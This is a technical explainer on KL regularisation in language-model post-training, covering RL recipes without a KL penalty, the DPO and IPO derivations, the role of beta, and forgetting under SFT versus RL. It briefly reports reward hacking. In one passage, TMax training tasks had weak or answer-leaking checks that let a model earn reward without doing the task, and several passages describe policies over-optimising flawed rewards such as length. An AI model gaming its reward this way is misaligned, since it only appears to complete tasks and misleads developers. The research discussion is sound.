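Responses have become longer and reward scales have changed, so the downward trend in coefficients doesn't show that developers have simply become less cautious. A coefficient of 0.001 on a long solution can produce as large a total penalty as 0.05 on a summary. Developers also seem to have dropped the penalty mainly in reasoning and agent training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations that train on human preferences still used a KL penalty in 2026.

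### Why recent recipes drop the penalty

The GLM-5 team removed the KL term to speed up improvement during reasoning training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also removed it in *DAPO*, an open recipe for long reasoning. They reasoned that a model has to move far from its starting point when it learns to write long chains of reasoning, so they saw no need to restrict that movement.

Dropping the penalty also removes the need to store the reference model and run an extra pass through it for every response. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of GLM-5 would take about 1.5 terabytes.

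The most direct comparison comes from TMax, where a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Ivison and colleagues improved stability in three other ways: they limited each update with DPPO, used higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, and sampled 32 attempts at each task instead of 8.

Their way of choosing a final model also made the penalty less useful. They trained for 500 steps, tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best, so a collapse after the best checkpoint would have done little harm. They expect longer runs to perform much better, and stability would matter more in those runs. They don't report the coefficient or plot reward against KL, so their result doesn't rule out that a weaker penalty would have helped.

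Training without a penalty didn't damage the other skills tested. The 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 44% to 53.5% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and from 73% to 91% on AIME competition mathematics. In both tests, though, the model could use the same terminal tools as in training, so the results provide little evidence about skills such as conversation or translation.

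### Evidence for keeping one

The argument for dropping the penalty because automatic checks are more reliable than learned reward models depends on the quality of the checks. For a revised version of TMax, the team asked a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge the original 14,601 training tasks. It labelled 76% of them as having a check too weak to test the result fully, and another 11% as leaking the answer. The judge may have been too strict, but even half that rate would leave many ways to earn reward without doing the task. The team repaired most of the tasks and discarded the rest. A KL penalty would have been a poor substitute for these repairs, since it discourages real improvements as well as shortcuts.

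The case for a KL penalty is stronger when the reward check can reject correct answers. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trains agents to operate graphical interfaces by comparing each action with a recorded demonstration, although another action might work equally well. Without a KL penalty, the policy's entropy fell sharply, which suggests it was settling on the recorded actions too early. A small penalty kept the entropy steady.

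The penalty also made offline scores a better guide to online performance. Developers of such agents often score single steps offline because running whole tasks is slow. Offline and online scores had a correlation of 0.76 across all the checkpoints in the study, and they agreed much more closely among checkpoints trained with a penalty. A plausible reason is that a policy near its reference mostly reaches familiar screens, where the recorded steps are a fair test. A team that selects checkpoints by offline scores may therefore benefit from a penalty even if it slightly lowers the training reward.

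Training on outdated samples is another reason to use a penalty. In Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, a well-placed penalty stabilised training. TMax also trains on slightly outdated responses but relies on DPPO for stability, so a penalty may be unnecessary when the training method already limits each update well.

Liu, Diao and colleagues kept the penalty in *ProRL* because they started from a model that could already reason coherently. There is more to lose by moving away from such a reference than from a pretrained model, which they argue is where recipes without a penalty often start.

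A penalty may not be the best way to protect older skills. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT lost ability on some public language tests during training. Raising β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, didn't fully fix this. Mixing in updates on pretraining text worked better, because it rewarded the model directly for keeping those skills. The GLM-5 team trained in several stages, without a KL penalty on reasoning, and used the last stage to recover skills that had weakened along the way. In that stage, the model is trained to match earlier checkpoints on its own responses.

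## Training directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces reward modelling and reinforcement learning with one loss on the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss in 2023 from the usual objective, reward minus β times KL. β would play the same part in DPO as in that objective if data were unlimited, but with real data it controls divergence much less reliably.

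### From the best policy to a loss

Under a KL penalty, the best policy for a reward r is the tilted distribution, π* = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model of human choices depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for every response to a prompt. Let y_w be the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Subtracting their rewards cancels Z:

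r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β · Δ

Δ = ln(π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

Δ is called the margin. The Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer y_w is then σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). DPO puts the policy in training in place of π* and minimises the average of

loss = −ln σ(βΔ)

In the two-response example, the reference gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, and the tilted distribution at β = 0.5 changes these to 0.351 and 0.649. The margin Δ of B over A is ln(0.649/0.2) − ln(0.351/0.8) = 2 nats, so βΔ is 1 and the predicted preference for B is 73%. If labellers choose B 73% of the time, minimising the loss produces exactly this policy without fitting a reward model.

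A predicted preference of 90% requires βΔ = ln 9, or about 2.2, so the margin Δ must be 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 4.4 nats at β = 0.5. These margins raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1 and 81 at β = 0.5. Fitting the same preference data therefore requires a much larger change to the policy when β is small.

Each update raises ln π(y_w) and lowers ln π(y_l), both with a weight of β · σ(−βΔ). The weight shrinks as the margin Δ grows, so pairs that the policy already separates well have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they left this weight out.

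Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) draws both responses in each pair from the reference model. Public datasets often contain responses from other models, so the DPO paper suggests first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using that model as the reference.

### When labels never disagree

The 73% in the example depends on having many labels for the same pair, some of them favouring A. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair. If that label favours B, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite margin minimises it, whatever the value of β. In the two-response example, the policy would end up always answering B, even with a β of 100.

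Azar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they argued that the separate reward model had been an important source of regularisation. The reward model's own loss has the same flaw, but in practice a fitted reward model gives two responses a finite gap in reward, g, so the best policy has a finite margin of g/β. DPO skips the reward-fitting step that produces this finite gap.

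Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

The IPO loss rises again once the margin passes 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 1 nat at β = 0.5. If a fraction p of labels favour y_w, the best margin is (p − 1/2)/β, which is finite even when the labels are unanimous. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that IPO maximises the probability of winning a comparison, minus a KL penalty, and doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. It also describes a small simulated choice problem in which DPO overfitted but IPO did not.

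### Responses outside the data

IPO limits the margin, but this does not limit the KL divergence from the reference model. Both losses depend only on the two responses in each pair, and the policy can move probability between that pair and all other responses without changing the margin.

Suppose the reference gives A and B probabilities of 0.4 each and a third response, C, 0.2. The data compare only A and B, and people prefer B 73% of the time. At β = 0.5, DPO's loss is lowest whenever B is 7.39 times as likely as A. These two policies both satisfy that:

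| | A | B | C | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.095 | 0.705 | 0.2 | 0.26 nats |
| Second policy | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.992 | 1.55 nats |

DPO's loss is the same for both policies, even though the second almost always gives C, a response that nobody has judged, and is far less likely to give the preferred response than the model was before training. A KL penalty would rule out the second policy unless C had a high reward.

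The effect can be extreme in a long response. If training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 10 nats and that of the rejected response by 40 nats, the margin is 30 nats. At β = 0.1, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.05, although the preferred response is now 22,000 times less likely.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, reproduced the problem in a toy model. They trained a small network to choose one of three actions at each step, first on a preferred sequence and then on a single preference pair. With DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, the probability of both sequences in the pair fell, while sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

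Shared weights probably explain much of why training can make the preferred response less likely. If every response had its own adjustable score, a small update on one pair could only make the preferred response more likely. But a language model uses the same weights to produce both responses, so lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers the probability of similar text, which often includes the preferred response.

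A fall in the probability of preferred responses isn't always a bad sign. When developers have already fine-tuned the reference on the preferred responses, those responses are roughly samples from the reference, so the average of ln(π/π_ref) over them is about −KL(π_ref‖π). This becomes negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. In the 2024 experiments, performance first improved as this average fell, and then got worse.

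### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

A DPO policy contains its own reward model, because β · ln(π/π_ref) is the reward it implies for any response. Errors in this implied reward directly change what the policy writes, so over-optimisation can occur even without a trained proxy reward model.

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues measured how win rate changes with KL divergence from the reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. With all three losses, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Runs that allowed more KL often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted the curves well, though a quadratic in √KL fitted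 about equally well.

IPO reached lower KL than DPO at the same settings and was less prone to over-optimisation. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and got worse soonest. These models are old and small by current standards, but *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with DPO on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

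Length is one feature that a policy can over-optimise. In the 2024 experiments, correcting for length changed the relationship between KL and win rate but did not remove the decline. The preferences may also conflict with what a developer wants. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, found that the preferred response was the longer one in 57% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a public dataset. For a separate criterion such as length, they compare the total worsening in pairs where the preferred response is worse with the total improvement in pairs where it is better. If the worsening is greater, they give the conflicting pairs less weight. This addresses a fault in the data, whereas staying close to the reference would only limit its effect.

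### Why a smaller β can mean less movement

The usual advice is to lower β to let the policy move further. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that this can fail because β also sets the size of each update. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size

β · σ(−βΔ)

At the start, Δ is zero and the gradient is β/2. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so halving β halves the first step. Kruzhilov measured the first gradients for β from 0.0005 to 0.01 and found them proportional to β to within about 2%.

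Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops when the gradient falls below some tolerance τ, because noise swamps it or the run ends. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

Δ = (1/β) · ln(β/τ − 1)

If β is at most 2τ, the gradient is already below the tolerance at the start and the policy hardly moves. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, a larger β gives stronger updates, but σ(−βΔ) also shrinks sooner as the margin grows. As a result, the margin reached in training increases with β until β is about 4.6τ, then decreases.

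Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B, a chat model with 4 billion parameters, using the HelpSteer3 preference dataset and SGD with a fixed learning rate of 0.0002. The last column below shows the formula's values with τ = 0.00064, multiplied by 0.35, the factor that best fits the average margins.

| β | KL per token (nats) | Average margin (nats) | Scaled formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | dead zone |
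| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | dead zone |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 133 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 94 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 7 |

Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 would increase divergence, as expected, but lowering it again to 0.0005 would nearly eliminate the divergence. The formula fits the shape well, but its two constants come from the same sweep, so the fit describes these runs and doesn't predict where the peak will be in another sweep. The policies near the peak had also moved very far from the reference model, since one nat per token comes to 500 nats over a 500-token response.

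The optimiser matters a great deal here. Adam and its variant AdamW, which most developers use, divide each update by a running average of the gradient's size. β multiplies both the update and this average, so it cancels. It stops cancelling only when the gradients are so small that a constant in Adam's formula, normally 10⁻⁸, dominates the divisor. Kruzhilov estimates that this halved the first updates at a β of about 0.00001 in one experiment and 0.0000007 in another. Typical values of β, from 0.01 to 0.2, are far higher, so the dead zone should rarely affect ordinary runs with AdamW. This agrees with the results of Rafailov and colleagues in 2024, in which KL clearly depended on β.

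The learning rate and the number of steps still matter with any optimiser. When labels are unanimous, the margin has no finite optimum, so the final policy depends on when training stops. Readers can infer little about divergence from a published β for DPO without also knowing the optimiser, learning rate and number of passes through the data.

Kruzhilov also points out that β in DPO combines two quantities. If λ is the KL coefficient in the original objective and s is the reward gap at which 73% of people choose the better response, then β = λ/s. Rafailov and colleagues' derivation sets s to 1. With λ fixed at 0.1, doubling the noise in labellers' choices would lower the appropriate β from 0.1 to 0.05. The preference data determine only the ratio, so we can't tell from a DPO run whether its β represents a weak penalty or noisy labels.

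### Equal losses can hide different policies

DPO's loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 gives the same loss, 0.31, as a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02. With SGD, the speed of training depends on the learning rate times β, so two runs with the same product can have nearly identical loss curves throughout.

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, another public dataset, in two runs, one with a β of 0.01 and the other with twice that β and half the learning rate. After the first pass through the data, the validation losses stayed within 0.005 of each other, but the final KL was 0.81 nats per token in one run and 0.28 in the other. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare responses, differed by about 14 percentage points after a correction for length. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs differed in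 KL by a factor of 10. The losses match only approximately, and on a noisier dataset they separated somewhat.

Choosing β by the lowest validation loss is therefore a mistake. Kruzhilov proposes a loss that is easier to compare:

loss = (1/β) · ln((1 + exp(−βΔ))/2)

This is DPO's loss minus ln 2, divided by β, so the same policy minimises both. Its gradient is σ(−βΔ), which starts at 1/2 for every β. Under the same stopping rule, the final margin always falls as β rises. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes −Δ/2, which pushes every margin up at a constant rate without limit. Kruzhilov found training at that limit less stable.

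The new loss doesn't improve the trade-off between reward and divergence. With SGD, it is equivalent to ordinary DPO with the learning rate divided by β, and tests with matched learning rates found no significant difference in benchmark scores. The experiments trained small sets of added weights on models of up to 4 billion parameters, so effect sizes may differ when developers train all the weights of a large model.

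Other training statistics are also poor guides to quality. In Rafailov et al. (2024), neither the loss nor the share of correctly ranked pairs predicted win rates among models of the same size. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained LLaMA-2-7B at 13 values of β and found that runs with a larger preference margin tended to do worse on logic questions, with a correlation of −0.91. There were only three such questions, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't establish a general rule.

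DPO never samples from the policy during training, so its logs don't contain the policy's KL from the reference. A developer has to measure it by sampling responses from saved checkpoints.

### Adding a restraint to the loss

The simplest remedy is to add an explicit KL term to the loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) did this after finding that models trained on dialogue preferences with DPO and IPO got worse at school mathematics and commonsense questions. Models trained with its method kept up their scores on both. This evidence is experimental and comes with no guarantee about the policy's true reward.

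A common alternative, which BoNBoN also uses, adds the fine-tuning loss on preferred responses, −α · ln π(y_w), where α is a small weight. In the example with three responses, a small α would select the policy that gives B 88%, A 12% and C 0%. This policy no longer drifts towards C, but its KL is 0.55 nats, compared with 0.26 if C had kept its original probability. The added term takes probability away from every response outside the data, including good ones.

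Some remedies have proven guarantees that depend on how well the data cover a good policy. Huang and colleagues, in their analysis of best-of-N, measure this coverage by C, the average ratio of a response's probability under that policy to its probability under the data. Barla and colleagues explain that DPO's guarantee instead depends on the largest C of any possible policy. A policy that always gives some bizarre response has an enormous C, so the guarantee is almost worthless even when the data cover good responses well.

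*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) solves this with χ² preference optimisation, which adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. With ρ = π/π_ref, the reward implied by the best policy changes from β · ln ρ to

β · (ρ + ln ρ)

up to a constant, and the new loss uses this in place of the logarithm alone. The effect on large ratios is dramatic. Suppose β is 0.1, the predicted preference must be 90%, and the rejected response keeps its reference probability. DPO has to make the preferred response 3.5 billion times as likely, while the χ² version has to make it only 20 times as likely. Rejected responses can still become extremely unlikely, since ln ρ dominates when ρ is small.

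Leaving out constants, the policy's true reward falls short of the good policy's by at most

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β

where ε is the statistical error in the estimated rewards. The best choice is β = ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, β is 0.005 and each term is 0.02. Four times as much data would halve ε, and so halve the best β.

Setting β this way requires knowing C. If a developer sets β = ε instead, the bound grows with C rather than with its square root. The proof also requires the responses in the data to come from the reference model. The guarantee for the added likelihood term similarly requires the data to cover the policy whose responses the term favours. UltraFeedback may not meet either condition, because its responses come from many models, including GPT-4.

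### Using disagreement between models

Barla and colleagues remove the need to know where the responses came from. Their method, PEPO, works in three steps:

1. Split the preference pairs into separate subsets.
2. Train a DPO-style policy on each subset, with a small adjustment that makes it less confident about its margins.
3. Give each response a weight equal to the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns it, after a correction that puts them on a common scale, and renormalise.

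Suppose two policies give one response probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01, and a second response 0.10 and 0.12. If we ignore the correction, each response's weight is the lower of its two probabilities. The weights are then 0.01 and 0.10, so the combined policy favours the second response, on which the two policies nearly agree. A response outside the data may gain probability in one policy by accident but is less likely to gain it in all of them.

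PEPO's guarantee depends on C for a single good policy, and the developer doesn't need to know C. But the proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, and its error bound grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible responses. For real text, the bound is far too large to be useful, so the case for PEPO depends on experiments.

The team trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, using each method's best checkpoint. For PEPO, they used an approximation that needs less compute and combines the policies token by token.

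| Model | PEPO | χ² preference optimisation | DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

With two or three policies, PEPO's win rate levelled off during training, while DPO's fell. In some cases, using too many policies lowered the win rate because each had less data. PEPO also generates text more slowly and doesn't produce a single trained model, so its result can't easily serve as the starting point for another stage of training.

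### When the reference prefers the wrong response

The reference can limit how much the policy learns from a pair. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs in which the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Suppose the log-probability gap is −3 nats under the reference and −1 under the policy. The margin is 2 nats, so at β = 1 the weight on this pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, even though the policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. About 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback were of this kind, even with a reference that had already gone through preference training.

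HyPO replaces the reference's gap with zero whenever it is negative, so the weight stays high until the policy itself favours the preferred response. In one run, the final policy ordered 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly, up from 55.9% with DPO. The full method also uses a better reference and a larger target margin. Averaged over two Llama models, it scored 8.9 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and replacing negative gaps with zero accounted for a little over half of that gain on its own.

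The early loss of training signal, which Yuan and colleagues regard as a failure, is partly an effect that a KL penalty is meant to have. In the two-response example at β = 1, the tilted distribution gives the better response a probability of only 40%, because the reference strongly favours the other. HyPO stops favouring the reference on such pairs, which lets the policy move further from it. HyPO offers no guarantee on divergence, and it reinforces the error when a label is wrong and the reference was right.

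### Collecting new pairs during training

All these remedies work with a fixed set of pairs. Developers can instead sample two responses from the current policy, have a person or a reward model choose between them, train on the result and repeat. If response C in the earlier example rises to a probability of 50%, half of all new pairs will compare C with A or B. If people dislike C, training on those comparisons lowers its probability again. According to Barla and colleagues, collecting new responses can also give a guarantee that depends on C for a single policy, but the procedure requires more resources.

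New pairs correct mistakes only to the extent that their labels are accurate. If a fixed reward model supplies the labels, the policy can over-optimise it, much as in reinforcement learning. Human labels avoid that problem, but each round must wait for people to read the responses.

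## Fine-tuning on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from the reference model but, unlike DPO, does not measure each response against it. The SFT loss contains no reference model, reward or penalty coefficient. How far the policy moves from the reference depends on the learning rate, the length of training, and how much the demonstrations differ from the reference model's outputs.

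### What the loss minimises

SFT minimises the average of −ln π(y | x) over the demonstrations. If the demonstrations for a prompt come from a distribution d, then

E_d[−ln π(y)] = KL(d‖π) + H(d)

The entropy H(d) doesn't depend on the policy π, so SFT minimises the KL divergence from the data distribution d to π, and the best policy is d itself. This is a forward KL with the data in place of the reference. It heavily penalises the policy for giving low probability to responses in the data, but gives it no incentive to keep any others. If a response appears in no demonstration, the best policy gives it probability zero, even if the response is good and the reference model often produced it.

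Suppose the reference solves a problem by algebra 15% of the time and with a diagram 5% of the time, and gets it wrong 80% of the time. If every demonstration uses a diagram, the best policy always draws one, and its KL from the reference is ln(1/0.05), or 3.00 nats. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives a formula that separates the cost of being correct from the cost of being correct in a particular way. For a policy that always succeeds, it reduces to

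KL(π‖π_ref) = ln(1/p) + KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺)

where p is the reference's success rate and π⁺ and π_ref⁺ are the two models restricted to correct answers. In the example, being correct costs ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and always using a diagram costs another 1.39. If both methods are equally good, the extra divergence buys nothing. In long answers by another author, the extra cost can be far larger than the necessary one. A difference in wording of 0.1 nats per token adds 50 nats over 500 tokens.

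A developer can avoid the extra divergence by sampling answers from the reference model, discarding the wrong ones and fine-tuning on the rest. The target is then the filtered model described earlier, which diverges from the reference by only ln(1/p) nats.

This figure assumes an unlimited supply of samples. With one correct answer per problem and many passes through the data, the policy with the lowest loss reproduces those exact answers. If the reference's own text averages 0.3 nats of surprisal per token, always producing the same 500-token answer gives a divergence of about 150 nats from the reference.

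### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much SFT and reinforcement learning make a model forget. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. The mathematics demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1 and the chemistry ones from GPT-4o, and they kept only correct answers. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated tests covering areas such as common sense, instruction following and coding.

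A single pair of runs could favour either method simply because of the settings chosen. The team therefore trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes, and traced the best score on the old tests at each level of new skill. As the new skill improved, the old scores barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference between methods. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started from higher scores, but SFT on chemistry still weakened their old skills.

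The team needed hundreds of runs trained to completion to find what predicts forgetting, so they used a small image classifier. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, accepting any even digit as the label for an even number. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

On the digit task, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), regardless of training method. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation. Reverse KL explained 93%, while measures of change in the weights or internal activations explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%. A developer can compute forward KL from the new task's prompts alone, without knowing which old skills are at risk.

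The correlation alone doesn't establish that KL matters more than the training method, so the team also varied the labels. They compared two arbitrary schemes, one of which labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The schemes gave different trade-offs between accuracy on the new and old tasks but the same relation between KL and forgetting. The team then drew "oracle" labels from the always-correct distribution nearest to the original network's, which preserves the network's relative odds among the acceptable digits. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. In this task, forgetting therefore depended more on the distribution that training reached than on the training method.

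The paper's appendix defines the oracle by forward KL, which is infinite for any always-correct labelling if the original network ever makes a mistake. The proofs use reverse KL, which gives the intended labels.

### Why on-policy updates find nearby solutions

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in where its text comes from and in whether it pushes down wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the chemistry task with four training objectives:

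| Source of text | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Outside sources | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples from the current policy and fine-tunes on the correct samples. SimPO is a preference loss without a reference model. The two on-policy objectives behaved alike, and so did the other two. For the same level of new skill, the on-policy objectives moved the model less and lowered its scores on the old tests less. Learning from wrong answers made little difference to forgetting.

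The team's theoretical argument treats training on a right-or-wrong reward as a repeated pair of steps:

1. Remove the wrong answers from the current policy's distribution, which leaves the nearest always-correct distribution.
2. Fit the model to that result by minimising forward KL.

Repeating these steps provably leads to the always-correct policy nearest to the starting model, even though the objective has no divergence penalty. The proof assumes that the family of policies has a particular geometry, which neural networks generally lack.

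Ordinary gradient steps are also much smaller than a full fit. Suppose each response in the algebra example has its own adjustable score. Exact policy-gradient training raises the score of a correct response in proportion to its current probability, so the score rises faster for algebra, the more common method. By the time the success rate reaches 99%, the odds of algebra over a diagram have risen from 3 to 1 to about 38 to 1. The policy is then 1.73 nats from the reference, compared with 1.54 for the nearest policy with that success rate and 2.91 for one whose correct answers all use a diagram. On-policy training thus ends near the nearest such policy but loses some variety. It is unlikely to adopt a style that the reference almost never produces, because that style rarely appears among the samples.

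### A weaker correlation and a different explanation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) agree that on-policy data protects old skills but question how well KL predicts forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on Countdown, SFT on a larger model's answers raised the puzzle score by 25 points but lowered the average on other tests by 36. GRPO raised the puzzle score by 60 points with no loss elsewhere. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following.

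Across two smaller models, three tasks and three methods, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52. This corresponds to an R² of 0.27, compared with 0.71 in *RL's Razor*.

Pooling the tasks explains part of the difference. The SFT models trained on Countdown diverged from their starting points by 800 to 1,250 nats and those trained on instruction following by only 25 to 61 nats, yet the amounts they forgot overlapped. But KL is also an unreliable predictor of forgetting within tasks. GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task, but when Chen and colleagues compared SFT on outside answers with SFT on the initial model's own correct answers, the model with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six. KL therefore separates on-policy training from SFT much better than it ranks SFT runs by forgetting. The KL estimates used only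 100 examples each, so noise may account for some of the reversals.

Forward KL tends to cover every peak of a target distribution, while reverse KL tends to settle on one, so SFT might seem the safer method. They simulated this with bell curves, using an old peak for existing skills and a new one for the task. When the policy was a single bell curve, forward KL forgot slightly less. By the time the policy had learned the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL, compared with 0.70 under reverse KL.

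The result reversed when the policy had two peaks, which is closer to a language model with many existing behaviours. Forward KL drew probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Reverse KL moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one almost intact. When the new task was far from both peaks, reverse KL also caused forgetting. On-policy training may therefore protect old skills much less when the task is unlike anything the model already does.

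*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for a two-peak model. Training with forward KL on new data alone drives the old peak's weight to zero. If old data make up a fraction λ of the total, the old peak's weight is exactly λ. The paper's reverse-KL objective has a target that already contains the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that comparisons like this depend on the targets as well as the direction of KL. Much of SFT's disadvantage in the proof comes from training on data that leave out the old behaviour.

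### Later tests of the KL relation

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a pattern that fits *RL's Razor*. When safety-trained models learned school mathematics, their safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew. Helpfulness dropped consistently at around 0.3 nats per token. Larger models kept more of both.

Other evidence is less favourable to a link between KL and forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught chat models new facts from documents and calculated eight correlations between KL on the training text and forgetting, which ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Each correlation used only six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be clearly distinguishable from chance. These results don't refute the link, but they don't support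 it in a setting where developers would like to use it.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) uses the same Qwen model and a science task, and proposes examining the model's internals because output KL doesn't fully predict forgetting. The model learned faster with SFT than with reinforcement learning, but SFT disrupted more of the attention heads that had supported old skills.

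The relation also lacks a mechanism, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. KL on the old tasks' prompts would be a more natural predictor. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a bound in which the rise in an old task's loss is at most a constant times the KL on that task's prompts. For small updates, however, KL scales with the square of the update's size, while the loss usually changes in proportion to the size, so the bound can fail unless the old task's loss was already near a minimum. Only experiments support using KL on the new task's prompts instead. This presumably works when the model's outputs on both kinds of prompt depend on the same weights, which is not guaranteed.

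### Fewer steps and smaller updates

The simplest way to limit drift is to stop training earlier. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 reasoning models on science solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. After two passes through the data, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 17 points on average across five older tests and scored 82% on the new task. In a five-pass run, it lost 38 points and scored 78%.

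Lower learning rates also help, though often at some cost. Chen and colleagues found that a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting but left the new skill short of its target, even with ten passes instead of two. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared several remedies on a set of invented news stories. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent:

| | New facts | Instruction following | Mathematics |
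|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 |
| Lower learning rate | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 |
| Low-rank updates | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 |
| KL term | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 |
| Documents rephrased by the model | 42.9 | 63.9 | 28.3 |

For this model, lowering the learning rate worked as well as any of the more elaborate remedies. The methods in the last three rows use the learning rate at which the model learned the most facts under ordinary fine-tuning, so they may do better if tuned separately.

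Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, adding their product to it. The two thin matrices together have far fewer parameters than the matrix they modify, but training them can still change the model's behaviour substantially. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 chat models on 1,000 examples of simple tasks such as writing headlines. The number of trained parameters was less than 0.5% of each model's parameter count, yet scores on general tests fell by 15 points on average, and by 21 points for the largest model.

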